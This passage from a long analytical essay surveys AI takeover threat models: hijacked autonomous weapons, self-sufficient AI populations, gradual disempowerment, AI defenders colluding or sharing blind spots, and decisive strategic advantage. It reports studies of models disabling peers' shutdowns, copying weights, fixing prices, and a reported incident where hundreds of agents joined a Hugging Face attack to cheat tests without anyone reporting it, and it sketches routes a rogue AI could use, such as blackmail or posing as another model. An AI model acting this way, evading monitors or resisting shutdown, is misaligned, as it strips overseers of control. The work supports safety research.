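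The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first steps. These plans may slip because the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for the command may require new laws, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. By December, support in Congress looked doubtful, judging by the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

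Someone plotting a coup with a human army has to find officers who will give the orders and soldiers who will follow them, but an AI that controlled the software of an army of machines would need neither. Hijacking machines is also more efficient than building them, because each hijacked machine strengthens the attacker and weakens the defender. If a state had 1,000 armed drones and a rogue AI had none, the AI could match the state by building 1,000 drones or by hijacking 500.

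The state can use its drones against the AI. The military analyst Mick Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, expects the new command to speed up work on counter-drone technology, and the Pentagon already has a task force for it. So the effect of automated weapons on the takeover threshold depends largely on how hard they are to hijack. If all 1,000 drones run the same software, a single flaw might let the AI take every one of them. If ten firms each supply 100 drones with different software, a flaw in one firm's software might give the AI only 100 and leave the state with 900. But a single system is cheaper to buy and maintain, so armies have a reason to accept the greater risk.

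### The self-sufficient AI population

An AI that won a war would still have to keep its computers running afterwards. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, proposed a milestone based on this requirement, the "self-sufficient AI population", as a clearer alternative to "artificial general intelligence". It is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

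This standard is very demanding. Just to avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the equipment that powers, houses and cools their chips. To grow, they might have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build new data centres and power stations. When a raw material ran short, they would have to find a substitute, which would eventually mean discovering new science. When she wrote, Cotra thought AIs clearly lacked these abilities.

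She nevertheless thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries.

Whether AIs are self-sufficient depends on the state of the world as well as their ability. AIs clever enough to run every power station would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations and the AIs had too few robots to replace them. Cotra points out that AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work.

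Later in the year, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described the stages of automation by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all its human workers disappeared. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero. Taking away farm machines would cut farmers' yields by well over 90 percent, but the machines would still produce nothing without farmers.

| Stage | What would happen without human workers |
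|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would collapse, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than it would without the AIs |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Cotra applied these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories and power stations. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it was already there. She expected parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. By then, she thought, AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than they need now, so automating production would mostly mean making enough robots.

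Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy, and says it would then be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. These AIs would be extremely capable, but they would need little of that capability to take over, because they would already operate the weapons and factories better than anyone else could.

### Why needing people makes an early takeover harder

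An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would not last long, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken equipment. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are among the easiest ways to defeat humanity, but they would also destroy an AI that still needed human workers. Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a precondition for wiping out humanity, though she adds that AIs might take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical work.

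Such AIs would have to govern the people whose work they needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AIs. These people could strike, sabotage equipment or leave, and the AIs would have to organise their work while keeping them from restoring human control.

The number of people an AI needs for a takeover will probably fall as automation spreads. Cotra says it matters a great deal whether the AIs need a million people or a thousand, because a thousand could be a small group of defectors and people the AIs had coerced. An AI that could recruit or threaten a thousand people, but could not govern a country, might therefore fail to take over today and succeed after enough automation, without becoming any more capable.

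### How long AIs would need human supply chains

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch around a university, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although they needed no great technical breakthrough. He thinks a general-purpose robot is much harder to make, because it needs hands that can feel how firmly they are gripping and has to work for years without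 expensive repairs. Once a good prototype exists, he expects producing 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots to take another 10 to 20 years.

Cotra thinks the bigger problem with today's robots is their brains, which AI is improving quickly. She also asked whether a steady doubling of robot production would settle the matter. DCNews reports that Bank of America forecasts sales of 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both are annual figures, sales would nearly double each year, and at that rate would reach almost 60 million in 2036. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but thinks nobody can predict when robots will become reliable. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

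Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. The remaining tasks would be spread across the world, because some of them, such as those at a mine in Chile, have to be done on site. Much of what workers know is also missing from the manuals. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could recover what was missing by trial and error. She also doesn't rule out that a superintelligence could skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks developing those might take decades too.

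Some sceptics go further and argue that a violent takeover would destroy the AI's supply chains. Electricity grids would fail within days without people to run them, and a war that disempowered humanity would also end the trade that keeps chip factories working. On this view, an AI would have to automate much of the economy before it could survive a war with humanity.

An AI could survive on the chips and solar panels people left behind. It could connect the chips directly to the panels, which can last for decades, and use a few remotely controlled robots to collect more of both. There would be hundreds of millions of chips to collect. It could later make its own chips by a slower and simpler method than today's factories use, because it would not have to compete on price. This seems possible but precarious, since the first few robots would have to repair one another and surviving humans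 could attack them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would not need such a desperate start, because it could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. This is compatible with most of Lee's argument, because an AI can run a factory for years with human workers who don't know who they are working for, or who know but need the wages.

Lee probably has the better case on robots. But he also thinks an AI could make all of a society's important decisions, and direct people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with this. Occupied populations have often kept working for rulers they hated, though, so the need for human workers is a safeguard only if enough of them refuse at the same time.

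### Mass harm by weak actors

Progress may also make destruction easier. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

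Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon have the same idea. Governments could ban glass and seize batteries, but extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities first.

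The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes this condition in three parts:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes;
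- there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved;
- people and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

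Bostrom's hypothesis is about destruction, whereas a takeover also requires control. An AI that still needed tens of millions of human workers would gain little by killing them, but it could gain a great deal by threatening to. If it could make bombs from batteries and glass, it could blackmail a government even if it were no cleverer than the officials. It might also use a smaller attack to create the kind of chaos that helped Pizarro in Peru. Once AIs were self-sufficient, they would no longer need human workers, and any technology that could kill nearly everyone would become a means of takeover. Automation therefore makes easily made weapons more dangerous.

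There are some signs that AI is making dangerous knowledge easier to get. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of how much they could help with biological or chemical misuse. Users can consistently get around the safeguards on these models. Models whose weights anyone can download are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

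The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely outcomes. His request for data is fair to anyone who claims there is a trend. But we can learn little from past data about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Its discovery would break any earlier trend.

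Bostrom says that progress can also end a period of vulnerability if people develop an affordable way to stop the harm, such as the defences against disease that Buterin proposes. Other protections limit access to the dangerous technology. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Bengio and colleagues want DNA orders to be screened worldwide.

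Bostrom thinks a general ability to deal with black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. This would make it much harder for an AI to recruit helpers in secret. But whoever controlled the surveillance system would have extraordinary power, and an AI would probably run it, because people could not review that much data themselves.

### Institutions that cannot do without AI

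People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken, even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants.

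They compare such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Security forces matter even more, because a government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot treat the population they come from too badly, or they may refuse orders or let somebody overthrow it. Automated forces would remove that constraint, and automated surveillance might allow a government to stop protests before they started.

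Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible end state in which people have lost all influence without anyone planning it. An AI that did want control could take over such a society more easily, because people would be less able and less willing to resist.

People lose the ability to do work themselves when they stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to replace accountants, they don't train as accountants and firms stop training new ones, so the resulting shortage makes automation necessary. Competition also makes people less willing to keep humans in control. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human defence planners may fear falling behind.

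Cotra's parity stage is a useful way to measure this dependence. Beyond parity, a sector would lose more by switching off its AIs than by losing all its people. A government that then found evidence, but not proof, that a widely used model was plotting against it might leave the model running, because turning it off could stop hospitals, payments and food deliveries for weeks. In that case, the AI wouldn't need the ability to defeat a shutdown attempt.

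Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If people lose their wages to automation, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens then depend on the state for money, but the state no longer needs their taxes, so they have less power to object to its other actions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check.

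Keeping people involved in important work may not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the people in them give up too much of their judgement, important work could depart from human values while people are still officially doing it.

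Dependence doesn't have to go that far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People depend completely on electricity, for example, but a hospital with its own generator can survive a blackout. It could also prepare to lose its AI system by keeping staff who can work without AI and a second system from another supplier. But trained staff cost more than a generator, and until a hospital needs those rarely used skills, it will look wasteful beside one that doesn't pay for them.

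Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). People losing their jobs and influence would have strong reasons to interrupt it, and at first they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of automation. Both arguments are plausible, and the result may well differ between countries and professions. Some institutions could become helpless without AI, while others, such as those in high-stakes fields that adopt it slowly, could still manage alone.

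### More copies with wider permissions

In the zero-day model, the attacker starts outside the system and has to find a way in. An AI agent with access to a company's email, accounts and software is already inside. To steal money, an outsider has to break into the payment system, but an agent that pays the company's bills only has to make a false payment look real, which takes much less skill. Karnofsky's argument was about how many copies an AI could have, but where those copies work also matters.

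People are granting such access quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that companies deployed many more AI agents in 2025 and let them do more without supervision, and that this continued into 2026. Each deployment also gives attackers another system to search for flaws, which can lower the threshold by itself, as in the simple model.

Some agents also have authority over other AIs. Developers of the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that staff may struggle to understand and check this oversight. A misaligned model in that position could approve its own successor, or ignore what another copy was doing, without hacking anything.

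Careful companies can limit these dangers. The Singapore report lists ten principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An accounting agent, for example, might be able to prepare a payment but not send it. Other principles require that people can trace an agent's actions to it and interrupt it while it is working. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. Companies' doubts about agents' reliability are also slowing adoption, which gives them more time to set the limits properly.

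Agents can also guard against one another, and a large company will probably have to rely on this because it has too few people to check everything. For example, it could require two agents to approve every large payment. This protects the company well if the two agents would rarely make the same mistake or pursue the same goal, but much less if both are copies of one model.

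## Whether AI defenders would side with humans

An AI that tries to take over in the 2030s will probably face a civilisation that gets much of its strength from other AIs, which will scan its software, run its laboratories, monitor its bank transfers and fly its drones. These AIs raise the takeover threshold only if they resist the takeover. People who argue that a more capable world is safer often leave this assumption unstated.

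A crude example shows how much depends on whether AI defenders would side with humans. Suppose that in 2026 the rest of the world has 20 units of strength from people and ordinary technology and 5 from AI. By 2036 people and ordinary technology still provide 20, but AI provides 80. Assume also that attack and defence are equally easy, so the stronger side wins. The table gives the strength that the attacker must exceed by itself.

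| What the other AIs do | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist the attacker | 25 | 100 |
| Stand aside | 20 | 20 |
| Join the attacker | 15 | 0 |

The same progress can quadruple the threshold, leave it unchanged or remove it, depending on what the other AIs do. They might also split, with some resisting and the rest joining the attack. In that case, about 53 percent of their combined strength would have to be on the human side in 2036 just to keep the threshold at 25. If that share were below 37.5 percent, the AIs that joined the attack could win without the original attacker.

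### Loyal defenders

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the most favourable case. Suppose misaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with loyal AIs control the other 99 percent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AIs. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AIs do, then by symmetry the misaligned AIs should expect to end up with about 1 percent of the influence over the future.

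The name comes from game theory. In a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. Christiano's assumption is that people can likewise "steal" any strategy a misaligned AI might use, and get about as much from it as the AI would. If so, the attacker's cleverness hardly matters, because the defenders are equally clever and have 99 times the resources.

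Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to build AIs that are as good at gaining influence for their owners as misaligned AIs are at gaining it for themselves. Other failures come from human weaknesses. People need food and clean air, so an attack can kill them without harming the machines. A very persuasive AI might talk them out of defending themselves. Many people care more about the next few years than about the distant future, and some will hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

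Some of these failures do much more harm than others. If people spend half of their resources on enjoying the present, the misaligned AIs' share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent and stays there if both sides then grow equally fast. Christiano thinks impatience would give misaligned AIs this kind of one-time advantage. A lasting difference in growth is worse. If the misaligned AIs double their resources every year, while the human side grows by only 50 percent because it stops to check its AIs' work, the misaligned share reaches 4 percent after five years, 15 percent after ten and half after sixteen. An engineered pandemic that destroyed 99 percent of the human side's strength, and none of the AIs', would immediately make the two sides about equal.

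A critic argued that loyalty could make an AI less competitive, because an AI that respects its user's wishes may also have to respect the user's mistakes, which a misaligned rival would exploit. The critic added that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that the user doesn't need to understand it. A user could ask the AI to make money and keep that money under the user's control, and the AI could then choose plans as sophisticated as its rival's. This answer is reasonable, but a user who cannot follow the plans also cannot easily check that the AI is still obeying the instruction. The strategy-stealing argument therefore depends on people having already solved much of the alignment problem.

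### Misaligned rivals

Misaligned defenders might still help people if their goals differ from the attacker's. One argument for this starts from the common picture of a misaligned AI as a single-minded agent that wants to use the whole world for its own goal. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips threatens both humanity and an AI that wants to fill it with pencils. Successive versions of one model could also be enemies if retraining changed what they wanted.

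Such an AI could not wait forever to attack, because the number of rival AIs would keep growing. Suppose its chance of beating humanity is 1 percent today and doubles every year, and that after beating humanity it would have to fight all the other AIs on equal terms. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, it does best to wait until it is almost certain to beat humanity. If the number triples each year, its overall chance of winning is highest on the first day, so it should attack immediately even though it will almost certainly fail. If there were many weak, misaligned AIs, they would therefore make a series of failed attacks, each of which would warn people.

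Any AI that came close to winning would also become the most urgent problem for all the others, so they would have good reason to help people stop it. To get rid of a competitor and gain people's trust, an AI could report that competitor's plot. In the example above, the leading AI would again have to overcome all 100 units in 2036, although none of its opponents was loyal to humanity.

The protection that rival AIs give humans could disappear quickly. The rivals would defend people only against plans that also threatened the rivals themselves, and they might cooperate against people who tried to switch them all off. Even a war between AIs that humans survived could be a disaster for humans. Wars between human states occasionally benefit some animals, but humans still decide what happens to those animals afterwards.

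The argument also assumes that rivals with incompatible goals have to fight. If two equally strong AIs compete for a world worth 100 and a war would destroy 20, each can expect only 40 from fighting, so both would do better to split the world and get 50 each. Political scientists say that two of the main reasons rational states go to war despite such deals are that states hide their strength and cannot trust each other to keep promises. AIs might have less trouble with both if they could inspect one another's code and prove what they intended to do. But nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its weights, and AIs would have as much reason as states to bluff.

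When a reader asked why AIs should coordinate at all, Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer. He thought that if developers made all the AIs by very similar methods, there was at least a reasonably high chance that the AIs would share many goals, or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. They might then be much more like one another than like us.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and destroy one another's work. Identical models can therefore fight if people give them conflicting tasks.

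But when Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, 98 percent of the runs with the newest, Claude Mythos 5, ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene, which is what people would want. Still, rivalry between AIs is a poor basis for long-term safety when smarter models can settle it within hours.

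Another Anthropic experiment turned out worse for outsiders. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Their goals conflicted, but they all gained from cooperating against the customers. Humans might be in the customers' position during a takeover.

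### Defenders that make the same mistakes

Defenders can also fail together unintentionally. Suppose two AIs check every suspicious event and each misses 10 percent of real attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If they always miss the same attacks, the second AI adds nothing and 10 percent get through.

AI models' errors can be more alike than those of human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.77, about 8 percent of attacks would get past both, compared with about 3 percent at a correlation of 0.2.

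A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another set, of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

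Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying AI from several suppliers may therefore protect a civilisation less as models improve, because the suppliers' models may become more alike. Some of the agreement could be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total.

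The software security tests described earlier also support this, since eight AI agents that reviewed the same code all missed the same 23 flaws. Copies of one model can be even more alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their new branch of a software project. An attacker that could deceive one such defender could probably deceive most of the others.

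Shared mistakes, like shared software flaws, are most useful to an attacker that thinks differently from the defenders. The capability such an AI needs for takeover could stay low even as the defenders multiplied, because each new copy would miss the same things.

### Models that favour other models

Researchers have also tested whether AIs protect one another on purpose. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song gave models routine jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another AI's work or managing the server that stored that AI. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other AI down. The instructions did not mention protecting the other AI. The model only saw documents showing that the two had worked together before.

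*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI by raising its score, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when its past dealings with the other AI had gone well, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. The models protected even AIs that had been uncooperative, though less often. These results are evidence against the theory that AIs will be glad to see their competitors removed.

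The results depend on an artificial story, and nobody knows why the models behaved as they did. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers had traced similar self-preservation findings largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, but Song said her team's prompts did not do this. The models may still have been playing a role or overextending a rule against harming people. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the team uses "peer-preservation" only to describe the behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent. It warns that an AI monitor that behaves this way might be reluctant to report another AI's failures. Saving another AI from deletion is also a much smaller step than helping it seize power.

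*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models treat models from their own family better than other models. It placed five models in seven realistic work settings where they could comfort another AI, share resources with it or protect it from harm. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were kinder on average to models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other copies of Grok worse.

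The label on a model affected Claude's behaviour more than which model it actually was. In one setting, Claude shared resources 51 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but 15 percent of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. A rogue AI might therefore get some help from Claude by claiming to be Claude. However, Cassel and colleagues did not show that this favouritism leads to collusion. When Claude monitored conversations between other agents, an apparent bias towards its own model family disappeared in a second test.

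Models also judge their own actions leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge whether actions were correct or safe. A model rated an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and the bias mostly went away when the model saw the same code in a new conversation. So this bias doesn't look like loyalty between copies, and people can avoid most of it by having a separate copy do the checking.

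### The Hugging Face attack

The best evidence about real plots comes from the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was growing fastest, over 90 percent quickly took part.

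The agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the tests, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Each member therefore needed less ability than a lone attacker would have needed.

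None of the 1,200 agents seems to have exposed the plot. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, found three that considered warning humans, but the investigators found no evidence that any tried. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than one in 100,000. Either the agents were far less likely than that to report one another, or their decisions were closely linked.

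But about 95 percent of these agents were copies of one research model, and all of them were trying to pass the same kind of test, so they were not rivals with goals of their own. Training may also have taught them to cooperate. Redwood Research suggests that training AIs to work for other AIs may teach them to do what their peers ask and copy their peers' behavior, even when the peers are misaligned. An AI from another company, without that training, might have behaved differently.

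The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part, because there was too much material to read by hand. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Cotra thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. Her estimate seems high as a measure of the ability to take over, since the agents could not have kept their own computers running. It is easier to accept as a judgement about how readily AIs will join a plot.

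### Preventing collusion

Drexler thinks people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. A conspiracy is easiest among a few similar AIs that know one another and can talk freely. People could use many AIs with different training and information, give them limited tasks, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work. A plotter would then have to trust every AI that might discover the plot, because a single report could ruin it.

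He also thinks defenders can act before stronger AIs arrive. They could use AIs with narrow engineering and planning abilities to build defences, test them against simulated attacks and limit the resources available to future attackers. A stronger AI would then have little chance of carrying out its plans.

Yudkowsky objects that AIs that spy on one another have to be good at thinking about minds and deception, which are dangerous abilities to give them. If they become generally intelligent, they may also learn to cooperate with the AIs they are supposed to catch. He would rather build a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds. He expects that plan to fail too, but considers it less bad. It also would not help a civilisation that already uses millions of general-purpose agents, which have to deal with people and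 with each other.

The experiments give Drexler some support, because copies with conflicting tasks did fight and a fresh copy judged code more honestly than the one that wrote it. But OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate despite its attempt to isolate them, and models from different companies are more alike than they seem. Drexler's plan would work much better if AIs were willing to report one another. With 1,200 agents, a secret plot is almost impossible if each has even a 1 percent chance of independently telling a human, so developers could gain a lot by training agents to report plots.

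## How large a lead over everyone else a takeover needs

Even if every other AI resisted a takeover, one AI might still succeed if it were far enough ahead of them. In Bostrom's scenario, a single project's AI improves itself so fast that nobody else can stop it. Many people expect the gap to stay small if takeoff is gradual, because several projects would advance together, copy one another and combine against the leader. To pull far ahead, a project would have to invent more than the rest of the world put together.

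In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a gap could still open, and gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Thirty years in a few months

His evidence comes from wars between states, whose strength he compares using Elo ratings from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them roughly a 15 percent chance of winning the war.

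Ratings can also compare armies from different years. Kokotajlo thinks Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, so it would probably have conquered everyone if the whole country had travelled back in time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks fighter planes could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He is not a historian and nobody fought the wars he rates, so the ratings are guesses, expressed as numbers to make them easier to compare.

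If technology advances 10 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes 3 years. At 100 times the pace, it takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

He uses a simple model to show how a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else. Each project finds innovations at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything published. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, while the leading project keeps 50 secret and the runner-up keeps 40. After five years, both can use 5,000 public innovations, but the leader has 250 secrets and the runner-up has 200. The leader then has the best technology in the world despite having found only a small fraction of the innovations.

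The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI company. The leader would not have to sell its best technology early, because investors or a government could pay its costs for years, as DeepMind's parent company did.

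In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but its lead shrinks to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, although at 10 to 100 times that pace they would equal only 5 to 50 years.

Rivals could also share their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage.

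### Germany without its suppliers

One critic objected that Germany could not have fought its 1939 war in 1910. It depended on trade with the Soviet Union, and tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods. It lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to conquer western Europe, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The critic expected the tanks to advance as fast as they could drive, then run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have seized Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, but later conceded that the critic might be right.

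The critic's other example was Afghanistan. When the United States invaded, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The Americans had an overwhelming advantage in equipment, but the invasion ended in political defeat.

How useful an AI's lead was would also depend on what the rest of the world could supply. If it designed chips ten years ahead of anyone else's, it would still need a factory able to make them. A lead in hacking would be easier to use, since the code would run on existing computers. A lead of the same length could therefore be much more useful in one field than in another.

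Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a small lead in one crucial field might be enough if attack is easier than defence there. For example, an AI that was ahead in biological weapons and moderately good at production and logistics could release plagues, then use drone factories it had bought legally to take over abandoned facilities. An AI that cared about people now alive could not use plagues, though, and might need a larger lead.

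Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the necessary lead to be large. They suggest that an AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons. If robots improve slowly, a leader might not be able to make enough drones before its rivals catch up.

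### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

A few months after publishing his argument, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

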